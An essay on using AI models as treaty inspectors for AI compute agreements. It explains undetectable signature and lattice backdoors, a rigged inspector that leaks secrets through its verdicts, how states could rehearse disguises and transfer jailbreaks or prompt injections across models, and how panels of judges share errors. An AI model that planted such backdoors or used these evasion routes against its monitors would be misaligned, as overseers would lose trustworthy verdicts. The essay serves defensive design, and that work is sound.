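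The parties could try to write the rule as a formula. A list of forbidden words is exact, and compliance with it is easy to prove, but the laboratory can rename the project. A limit on automated experiments is also exact, but it would stop the weather researchers and still let a patient violator continue below the limit.

They could also define compliance as whatever the agreed AI inspector decides. This is a formula with billions of terms, but a proof system can handle it. However, the proof, like an enclave's attestation, covers only what the inspector answered. If the state finds a record x of forbidden research for which A(x) = "compliant", completeness guarantees that the state can prove that answer. The disguised job 412,007 could pass this way.

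### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove to a simple, fixed checking program that the answer is right. The checker tests whether the answer is true, whereas a proof about the inspector's computation shows only that the model gave that answer.

Their demonstration used a small language model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model can prove it by supplying two more numbers, −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

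84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The checker can confirm this with a few lines of arithmetic, without understanding how the model found its answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that this guarantee protects the checker against every prover, however deceptive, but covers the model's success in convincing the checker only on average over some range of inputs. The model may therefore fail to prove a correct answer on some inputs, but it can't convince the checker of a wrong one. For a treaty, this would turn missed violations into unproved cases, which the parties can investigate.

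*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that the method needs a checker people have designed for the task. In that work, the checker is trained as well, which extends the method to less exact tasks but gives up the guarantee that holds against every prover.

Interactive proofs can still cover a very large range of tasks. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that they exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. So a simple checker can verify answers to extremely difficult questions, as long as somebody can state them exactly. "Is this propaganda?" can't be stated that exactly, though a person may find it easy to answer in most cases.

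Self-proving models could leave less to the inspector's judgement if the parties rewrote some of their rules. An agreement could require the state to run only programs that come with a proof of some exact property, such as never changing a model's weights. No general method can find such proofs for arbitrary programs, but the state would be responsible for finding them, and it could write its programs with the proof in mind and have an AI model help. The agreement could also list permitted forms of request instead of forbidden purposes, and a fixed program could check each job against the list. Honest users would need special approval for useful requests that fit no listed form. The AI inspector would then have to judge only those exceptions and any requests whose listed form is loose enough to hide a forbidden purpose.

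## Can rival states trust the same inspector?

Enclaves and proofs can show that the agreed model produced a verdict, but rival states first have to agree on a model. The inspected state fears that the model will leak its secrets or accuse it falsely, while the inspecting state fears that the model will miss violations. Both worry that these failures could come from honest mistakes or from backdoors planted by the other side.

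Both states will want to examine the model before they accept it. If the inspected state can't examine the weights, it has to show its secrets to a program that its rival may have rigged. But access to the weights gives it a copy on which it can test adversarial inputs before the inspection. Letting the inspected state supply the model would be worse, because it would have the copy and could also have planted a backdoor.

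Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem with much simpler machines, and they never fully solved it.

### Certification and authentication

Information barriers protect a warhead's secrets, but *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that the two sides then have to check the barrier itself for hidden functions that could leak or falsify data.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of check on inspection equipment. In *certification*, the host, which owns the warheads, makes sure that the equipment is safe and won't reveal secrets. In *authentication*, the inspectors make sure that the readings are genuine. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain that the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, since whoever goes last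 could alter it.

New START gave the host a lot of access to the inspectors' equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who used their own neutron counters had to send them to the host country 30 days ahead. The host had eight hours to partly take them apart while the inspectors watched, and it stored them between visits. The inspectors mostly checked that the counters responded to a test source. Both sides could accept this because the counters were simple and were used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

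Measuring real warheads would give the host a stronger reason to cheat. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a hidden switch that lets the operator force the equipment to give a false result. The host could present a fake warhead, use the switch to make it pass, and keep the real one. The information barrier hides this cheating because it keeps inspectors from seeing the data that would expose the fake. A sealed AI inspector also hides cheating by keeping such data from them.

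MacArthur and his colleagues at Los Alamos proposed a procedure that gives both sides some assurance:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The host certifies several identical units.
3. The inspectors pick one unit at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home.
4. They take the second unit apart and compare it with the agreed design.
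5. The two sides test the first unit together and then use it.

The host has the last private look at every unit, but it doesn't know which one the inspectors will use. Suppose there are five units, the inspectors take one home, and the host has rigged j of them. The chance that the inspectors use a rigged unit and take home a clean one is

j/5 × (5 − j)/4.

The host's best chance of success is 30 percent, when it rigs two or three units, but the inspectors then have at least a 40 percent chance of taking a rigged unit home. This assumes that they would recognise the rigging when they saw it. They also have to guard the chosen unit inside the host's own facility until they use it. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that people often invoke random selection without understanding its practical difficulties.

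### Why complex devices never won both sides' trust

Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, between 1999 and 2001. It sorted a warhead's gamma rays into 16 energy ranges and compared the counts with those from a reference warhead. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET used a more precise detector and a purpose-built computer with no permanent storage for the measurements, so switching it off erased them.

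Even TRIS had parts that were hard to check. Weber, Strother and colleagues report in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the component that sorted signals in the original version sat outside the protected part of the case. A programmable chip inside also held data that the software checks did not cover.

The most ambitious attempt to use such equipment was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on placing material from dismantled weapons under international inspection. Their information barrier would have answered a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) notes that this method is weak because the questions have to be broad to keep the answers from revealing secrets. Broad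 questions are easier for a fake to satisfy. The three partners developed prototypes and a model agreement but never put the system into use.

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to check it. In 2024, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem.

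This record has more than one cause. The host will not let a device near its warheads without first having private access to it, which also gives the host a chance to tamper. The inspectors can't use the detailed readings to look for tampering, because those readings would reveal the secrets the host is protecting. Modern electronics make both problems worse, because an added part can go unnoticed among the millions on a chip.

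Some researchers have responded by making the equipment simpler. Glaser and colleagues built an information barrier that runs on the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with a few thousand transistors. Its designers could hardly have hidden a switch in it to rig these inspections, because nobody had yet imagined them. The reference data consist of 12 numbers on a punched card, and the machine displays the card's fingerprint each time, so the host can't swap the card unnoticed between visits. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* instead has the host supply the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspecting party write the program that runs on it.

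Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering from a device's behaviour. Before handing over a gamma-ray detector, an inspector takes a long series of measurements with randomly chosen settings, and repeats the same series when the device comes back. Tampering should change some results by more than chance would explain.

The researchers rigged their own detector in two ways. The first added 10 percent to the counts between two and three on a Friday afternoon, when the inspection was due, so that a warhead missing a tenth of its nuclear material would pass. It left the measuring program untouched, so a fingerprint of that program would have looked normal. But the random settings included the clock, and 38 of 100 repeated measurements raised an alarm. The second adjusted the counts whenever the total looked unusual, and 70 of 100 measurements exposed it. An untouched detector raised one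 false alarm.

These results depend on the random settings happening to trigger the rigged behaviour. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their test would have missed an alteration that responded only to weapons-grade material, because they used radioactive caesium. The method may also be of limited use for information barriers, which typically release one to six bits.

### Why a neural network is harder to clear

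Software avoids some of these difficulties. Every copy of a model is identical, and a fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed it, so the two sides don't need to choose units at random. Each side can also test its own copy with harmless records for as long as it likes and see everything that happens inside the model.

But a fingerprint shows only that both sides have the agreed file. Inspectors who take a TRIS unit apart can compare it with a design that explains what each part is for. A language model has no such design, only billions of weights produced by training. MacArthur and colleagues advise each side to refuse any "black box" from the other, meaning any component it doesn't fully understand. By this definition, a language model is a black box even to the company that trained it.

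Examining an AI inspector might never be enough to show that it can be trusted. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal.

Their simplest construction uses *digital signatures*. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. Suppose an AI inspector A reads records made of a main part m and a less important part z, such as the last digits of some measurements. The model's maker adds a signature check, to produce a new inspector B:

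B(m, z) = "compliant" if z is a valid signature of m, and A(m, z) otherwise.

On ordinary records, B behaves exactly like A. The key's owner can make any violation pass by replacing z with a signature. An examiner who tried a trillion random values of z every second would not expect to find a valid one within the age of the universe. Seeing some doctored records doesn't help the examiner either, because a signature for one record is useless for another.

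"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let T be any test that runs in a feasible time and answers 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[T(B) = 1] − Pr[T(A) = 1]|

is negligible for every such T, so that no test does noticeably better than guessing. *Black-box* undetectability covers tests that only submit inputs and see the answers. *White-box* undetectability covers tests that also read the weights.

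The signature construction works on any classifier and is black-box undetectable, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them. An examiner with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but still could not find a single record on which A and B differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability only for simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose weights are random. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure but draws the random weights from a rigged source. Telling the rigged weights from honest ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

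*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the result to deep networks. Its backdoor lets the trainer alter any input a great deal while barely changing the network's output. The network might then give almost the same output for a record of a violation as for an innocent one. The weights of honestly trained and backdoored networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner tell them apart.

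Bogdanov and colleagues report a flaw that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. Someone without the key could fool that network more effectively than the key's owner could, so the backdoor gave its owner no real advantage. The new backdoor does give its owner an advantage, but the network must begin with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses the input, and the later layers must meet further conditions. Leading language models don't have this form. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an earlier construction that covers language models, but it is far from practical, and even the honest models it starts from must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

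The theorems therefore leave open whether anyone could hide a white-box undetectable backdoor in a practical AI inspector. But they show that testing a model's answers alone cannot establish that it has no backdoor, however long the tests last.

A signature backdoor would be easier for the inspected party to use, because it supplies the evidence and can insert the signature. The inspecting party can't write in its rival's records, so it would need a backdoor triggered by something already in them or by its own choice of which records to inspect. If the two sides select the records using jointly generated random numbers, the inspecting party can't use the selection to trigger a backdoor.

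### Searching for planted behaviour

Most backdoors that researchers have planted in real language models aren't hidden with cryptography, and methods for finding them are improving. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

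*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds prompts close to a trigger without setting it off. One model repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a certain deployment marker, and the method ranked phrases about deployment first. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method found requests disguised as role-play by an old-fashioned character. In both cases, an examiner would know what to investigate. But these triggers have a meaning, so related phrases leave traces in the model. A trigger that is a digital signature has no related phrases, because a nearly valid signature does nothing.

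Examiners can also watch for a backdoor while it operates. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that compares the meaning of a model's answers with a normal baseline. In a small test on one backdoored model, it was right 92.5 percent of the time, with no false alarms. This method wouldn't help much with an inspector whose answer is a single word. Probes that read a model's internal activity look more suitable. In controlled experiments in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a probe given one normal and one backdoored response would rank the backdoored one as more suspicious over 99 percent of the time. The two sides could run such a probe alongside the inspector, but a state that knew about the probe could train its backdoor to evade it.

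Examiners do worse when they don't know what to look for. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) had one team train pairs of similar models, with a fault planted in one model of each pair. Another team tried to identify the faulty model, which they could have done half the time by guessing. In the first round, the faulty model was an image classifier that labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck.

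| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the pictures | 58% |
| Comparing the networks' internal features | 60% |
| Finding which pixels influenced the answer | 73% |
| Computing adversarial inputs | 82% |
| Computing adversarial inputs, with a hint | 100% |

Even the best method didn't reveal the triangle. Faults in the language models were harder to find. They included recommending false cures and promoting a brand of detergent, and most attempts to detect them in the models' internal workings failed. Balappanawar and colleagues concluded that effective audits of language models need some hint about the fault. Their examiners knew that exactly one model in each pair was faulty and could compare the two, an advantage that treaty examiners would lack.

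A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) gives the example of a calculator that is right on most sums but may be wrong on 595 + 1,431. The user picks a random number r, asks for (595 + r) + (1,431 − r), repeats this with other values of r, and takes the most common answer. Whoever rigged the calculator can't know which sums it will receive. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that similar methods work for certain classes of problem, without access to the model's weights.

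The method needs a rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Addition has such a rule, but nobody has found one for questions like whether a job is propaganda. Rewording each record at random before the inspector reads it might destroy a signature hidden in exact digits, but it might also remove details the inspector needs. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues also describes a version of the backdoor that uses error-correcting codes to survive some changes.

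### Would training the model together solve the problem?

If neither side trusts a model the other trained, they could train one together. Both would approve the code and data and monitor the computers during training.

Watching the procedure isn't enough if one side supplies the random numbers. In the white-box construction, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and plants the backdoor just by rigging the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the two sides generate the numbers jointly, as they would in Cankaya's network gateway. This would prevent any backdoor that depends on rigged numbers.

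Verified training wouldn't make the data safe. A large language model learns from trillions of words, many of them from the public internet, and either government could have planted pages there years earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that verified training works best when one party contributes only computing power. If that party also contributes expertise, the other side has to judge whether an unusual choice of method is clever or suspicious.

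Cost and secrecy are further obstacles. Two rivals would have to share some of their best training methods or settle for a weaker inspector. They could save money by jointly fine-tuning an existing open model, but the result might inherit any backdoor in it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under the standard training method.

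An older model might be a reasonable compromise, for the same reason that Glaser and colleagues chose an old processor. A company that released a model before anyone proposed the treaty would have had little reason to plant a backdoor for it. But such a model would be less capable than current ones and, like a jointly trained model, would leave the inspected party with a full copy to rehearse against.

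### Secrets in a verdict

A one-word verdict can leak a valuable secret, even though it carries so little information that the inspected state might accept an unfamiliar model as the inspector. Suppose the inspecting state wants to know whether a rival laboratory has adopted a certain training method, which the treaty permits. It plants a rule that makes the model answer "violation" whenever the method appears in the laboratory's files.

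Suppose also that the inspecting state initially thinks there is an even chance that the laboratory uses the method, and that the inspector raises an honest false alarm in 2 percent of inspections. If the laboratory has broken no rules and the verdict is "violation", the probability that it uses the method is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 98 percent.

The inspecting state would learn from a "compliant" verdict that the method was absent from the files. After a deliberate false accusation, the laboratory may eventually prove its innocence, but its rival would already know that the files contained the method. Because inspectors also raise false alarms by accident, the inspecting state could call the deliberate one a mistake. It couldn't do this often, since repeated accusations that were all overturned on appeal would look suspicious. A majority vote among models from several countries would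 also make such a signal harder to send.

More detailed verdicts would make appeals easier but leak more. An inspected state can't easily answer an accusation that doesn't say what it did wrong. If the inspector names one suspicious record out of the monthly sample of 3,000, however, the choice of record can carry up to

log₂ 3,000 ≈ 11.6 bits,

nearly as much as a year of one-word verdicts. The inspector could give the record's number only to the inspected party, which would stop this leak. But a party that was cheating would then learn which of its disguises had failed.

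### Who should run the inspector?

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The number of parties to an agreement best predicted who did the inspecting.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties (61 mechanisms) | Agreements among more parties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
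| A body set up by the treaty, or an existing outside body | 5% | 47% |

In the larger agreements, bodies set up by the treaty carried out 26 percent of the mechanisms, and existing outside bodies carried out 21 percent. The parties' own inspectors tended to have deep access to particular items, such as a missile, while inspectors from institutions tended to have access to wider areas.

Institutions ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 13 challenge inspections and the data cover what agreements provided for, not how well the inspections worked. Institutions are also more common in agreements with many parties, which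 may need challenge inspections for other reasons.

On this record, an agreement between the United States and China would most likely have each inspect the other. As MacArthur and colleagues describe for nuclear visits, each host will later be the inspector, which gives it a reason not to abuse its position. Either side can also veto equipment it dislikes. The prospect of swapping roles is a weaker restraint when both sides use the same AI inspector, because a party that secretly held the key to a backdoor in it could benefit both as host and as inspector.

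A third party doesn't have a rival state's stake in the result. According to the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an inspected state may find it easier to believe that a third party isn't trying to steal its information or sabotage its equipment. But third parties may take longer to set up, and they lack the intelligence services of major powers. The paper suggests compromises, such as a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

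An international inspection body could hire neutral staff more easily than it could find a neutral model. The companies that train the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese, so the body would probably have to start with a model from one of the rivals or accept a weaker one. Its staff could supervise the tests and keep the records, but they would find it as hard as anyone else to show that the model's weights contained no backdoor.

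### Open or secret methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers whether the parties should publish how their verification works. Publishing lets outside experts look for weaknesses and helps both sides develop trust in the methods. But a potential cheat can study the same details, which is especially risky if there isn't time to make the methods airtight. The RAND paper suggests it may be best to publish some methods and keep others confidential, so that a cheat has to worry about both.

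Nuclear engineers could reveal how their instruments worked with less risk than the developers of an AI inspector can. A host that knows exactly how a neutron counter works still needs plutonium, or something that behaves like it, to produce the right reading. Cryptographers go further and design systems to stay secure even when an opponent knows everything except a short secret key, so they can publish the design and replace the key if it leaks. An AI inspector has no such key, because its resistance to being fooled is spread across all its weights, which both sides want to examine.

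The parties can keep some things secret without asking either side to trust a system it can't examine. For example, they can publish how they draw the sample but keep the draw itself unknown until the inspected party has committed to its records. Hiding the AI inspector's weights would do more to prevent the inspected party from rehearsing attacks, but that party would then have to accept the findings of a model it could not examine.

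## Can the inspected party be kept from rehearsing?

To rehearse, a state needs a copy of the inspector or a good substitute, and the ability to fail in private. Otherwise it has to make its first attempt on the real inspector, and a single attempt on one of the best recent models rarely succeeds.

Negotiators could hide the inspector's weights, have several inspectors vote, choose the inspector only after the state has committed to its evidence, or keep the evidence for better inspectors to examine later.

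### An inspector with secret weights

A commenter on *Auditor in a box* asked whether the model had to be open to both sides. If only the inspecting party has the weights, the inspected state can't use them to compute attacks against the model. That state would distrust the model, but the commenter thought this might be acceptable, because a rigged model that can output only one bit can't leak much.

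The inspected state would also lose a safeguard. Without the weights, its own computers in the sealed room couldn't repeat the inspection and block a false verdict. It could still restrict the output to one word sent at a fixed time, but it would need an appeal to tell a false accusation from an honest one.

The secret weights would also have to be stored on a computer in the inspected state's territory. If the state could open the machine or break its secure enclave, it could copy the weights. Guards from both sides would make that harder, but the inspecting party would need guards at every site where the model runs.

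*Auditor in a box* describes a compromise in which both sides examine the main model, and each side puts its own secret filter in front of the model to look for planted instructions. Each side has to trust only its own filter. The filters can read the data but not change them, and can return only a few bits. The state can then rehearse against the model but not against its rival's filter. This is a good defence against prompt injection, but it would not catch job 412,007, the disguised propaganda, because that job contains no planted instruction.

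### Theft and imitation

The inspected state's spies would have a strong reason to steal a secret inspector. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* says that most researchers at AI companies could plausibly steal model weights if they tried hard and were fairly creative. It recommends that researchers work through a restricted interface instead of having direct access to the weights. A government could limit access to its inspector in the same way.

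A theft of the inspector's weights might go unnoticed, because the owner still has them. Replacing them is much harder than changing a stolen password, since the inspecting party needs a different model, and a lightly retrained version of the old one may have the same weaknesses. But the thief gains nothing for records that it committed to before the theft. The inspecting party therefore has a reason to change inspectors on a schedule, without waiting for signs of a leak.

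A state might also try to reconstruct the inspector from its verdicts. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) did this for small image classifiers, using only their final answers, but the computation required limits the method to networks with few neurons. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that one step of a later, faster method can become exponentially harder as a network gets deeper. A language model is far larger than any network in these experiments, and monthly one-word verdicts give the state very little information.

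The state could also test a disguise without reconstructing the whole model, by trying it on a few forbidden jobs and seeing whether the verdict is "compliant". In the data centre with a million jobs a month, a sample of 3,000 records has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one of 100 forbidden jobs. A "compliant" verdict would usually mean that the sample missed them, so it would be weak evidence that the disguise works. With 1,000 forbidden jobs, the chance rises to 95 percent and a "compliant" verdict would be much stronger evidence, but the state would run a real risk of exposure.

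Appeals could give the inspected party more chances to rehearse. *Auditor in a box* warns that a dishonest party could keep resubmitting slightly altered evidence until something passes, and proposes recording every rejection and appeal in a public ledger that nobody can edit. An honest party would have an occasional correction on its record, while one testing what it could get past the inspector would accumulate many rejections. The ledger would keep a party from hiding its failed attempts on the real inspector, but the party could still practice privately on a copy or a substitute.

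### Do attacks carry over between models?

A state without a copy of the inspector can rehearse on another model and hope that the result works on the real one. When an input made for one model also works on another, researchers call it *transfer*, and they have observed it for over a decade in many kinds of data and model. One explanation in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) is that different models learn to rely on similar fragile patterns. The models can differ greatly in size. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) shows a jailbreak made for a model with 70 billion parameters that also works on one with 125 million. In the other direction, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes short phrases found using small models that raised the scores given by large ones.

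The most detailed evidence comes from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Whether an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, and the 44 attacks that had beaten it worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1 to 5 percent of the time, and none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

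Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack able to beat strong safety training exploits a general weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker models. This suggests that a state could usefully rehearse on a model as robust as the secret inspector, but not on a weaker one.

These transfer rates should be read with some caution. Contestants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make transfer look easier than it is. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) describes transfer as inconsistent and finds it more likely when the attack is strong and the two models represent text similarly. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 percent of attacks transferred in an earlier contest.

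The evidence on models acting as judges is older. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that attacks developed on small open models worked on other open models 51 to 63 percent of the time, but on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 22 to 35 percent of the time. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) used material closer to a treaty inspection. Injections planted in compliance documents succeeded 84 to 90 percent of the time on three small open models, 55.8 percent on GPT-4o and 10.7 percent on Claude Sonnet 5. Four kinds of injection almost never worked on Sonnet 5, so most of its failures came from other kinds, which a state could soon identify if it were able to test the model.

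Secrecy may still deter a cautious state, because even an 81 percent chance of success is too low for one that will accept only a 1 percent risk of exposure. A state with a copy of the inspector can keep searching until it finds a disguise that reliably passes. If it has only a substitute, it may find a disguise that would pass, but it can't safely confirm this.

The inspecting party also cannot confirm that its secret inspector is secure. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts, and warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. If all attempts were alike, 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about 0.05 percent, but that estimate would not apply to a state, whose attempts would differ from those in the test.

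### Several inspectors and a vote

Suppose five inspectors from different makers read the same records, and a given disguise fools each of them with probability p = 0.2. If they fail independently, the chance that it fools a majority is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If a single alarm is enough for a "violation" verdict, the disguise has to fool all five inspectors, which has a probability of p⁵, or about 0.03 percent. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each inspector wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent months, almost 10 percent of those months will trigger at least one alarm.

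All this depends on the inspectors failing independently. Suppose instead that half of each inspector's failures come from a weakness that all five share, so that one disguise in ten fools all of them, and that the other half are independent.

| Rule | Independent failures | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must raise an alarm | 5.8% | 11% | 20% |
| One alarm is enough | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

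The percentages are the chances that the disguise passes. Adding inspectors can't bring either figure in the middle column below 10 percent, because the shared weakness affects the new inspectors too.

Current models do share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than nine times in ten, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

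n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For these three, ρ was 0.56, so the panel was worth only about 1.4 judges. Using different companies didn't help much, since three of Google's Gemini models shared errors to about the same degree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly a thousand questions, when independence would predict fewer than one.

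Panels that mix strong and weak models have less correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the weak models make more mistakes, and a mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) likewise found that many combinations did worse than their best member.

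Another reason to choose the inspectors' makers carefully is that an inspector from the company that made the data centre's model might overlook some of that model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model judging another's answers tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, especially when both models come from the same provider. Checking the inspectors against one another doesn't solve this because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, an error they consistently share produces no contradiction to detect.

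All of these errors happened without an attack. Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of models against deliberate attacks, which succeeded against individual models 25 to 74 percent of the time. The rate fell to 15 to 27 percent for mixed committees of five, and to 10 to 19 percent for committees of seven. Voting helped, though the models were old. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual theorem about majority voting can't by itself explain such gains, because it assumes independent members.

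A state with copies of all five inspectors would search for a disguise that beats as many of them as the voting rule requires. Under majority voting, it can ignore the two strongest and work on the other three. That is a serious problem if the makers have to come from five countries, because some of the models will probably be well behind the leaders. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, warns that weaker models are at greater risk once attackers have access to advanced ones. The single-alarm rule would make cheating hardest, because the state would have to beat the strongest inspector as well. But the state also has the most reason to reject that rule, since it would let any one maker accuse the state falsely. Majority voting prevents that unless three makers collude.

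### Choosing the inspector after the evidence

The parties could approve several inspectors and draw one at random once the state has committed to its records, instead of running them all. *Auditor in a box* suggests this because an input that confuses one model usually won't confuse another. The draw also keeps computing and false alarms at the level of a single inspector. Suppose the parties approve five models and inspect monthly, and a disguise beats four of the five. It would pass in about four months out of five, but its chance of passing every inspection for a year would be under 10 percent. The draw doesn't help against a disguise that beats all five.

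The parties can also choose the wording of the inspector's questions at random. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports an experiment in which changing the template for the judge's instructions shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. With five models and 200 versions of the question, there are 1,000 possible inspections. A state could test each disguise against all 1,000 in private, so random choice rules out only disguises that depend on a particular model or wording. Dziemian and colleagues found a more general attack template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The parties would also have to test every wording beforehand, or the draw might pick a weak one.

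Drawing the sample late, which forces the state to disguise every forbidden job, needs no such testing and is hard to object to.

Timing could also ease the conflict over who sees the weights. The inspecting party could commit to a new model at the start of the month but keep the weights secret. Once the state has committed to its records, the inspecting party hands over the weights, and the state examines them before the model reads anything confidential. This way, the state has no copy of the weights while it composes its evidence, and no unexamined program reads its secrets. Its computers in the sealed room can also repeat the inspection.

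A cheating state could use the examination period to run its own records through the model, discover that they will fail, and claim to have found something suspicious in the weights. An objection should therefore lead to a random draw from a reserve of models that the inspecting party has also committed to, not to a cancelled inspection. This arrangement uses up models quickly as well, since the inspected party can practice on each one after its release. The next model must differ enough that attacks on the old one don't transfer, and building a new inspector every month would be expensive.

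### Inspectors that don't exist yet

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that later inspectors return to old records. A state that cheats would then also have to fool models that nobody has trained yet. Both sides could examine each new model before it reads the old records, because the state can no longer change those records.

Some evidence suggests that later models would catch attacks that earlier ones missed. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so at least 64 percent of the attacks that beat the older model must have failed on the newer one. But newer models aren't always much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers with fifteen attempts beat GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0 percent of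 the time, hardly less than the 20.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

The state would have to keep the records and produce them on request. At 2,048 tokens per job and about four bytes per token, a million jobs take up roughly 8 gigabytes. The system overview also discusses a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day, which at the same length would produce around 50 million gigabytes a year. The parties could save space by keeping only the records sampled each month. In the example, a year of samples would still contain about 36 forbidden jobs, and a later inspector would need to recognise only one of them.

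*Auditor in a box* describes a design for encrypted company logs in which only the enclave holds the key, and only the same approved program on the same chip can recover it. This protects the logs well, but they would become unreadable if the chip broke or the program changed, so a treaty would need to settle in advance how later hardware gets the key.

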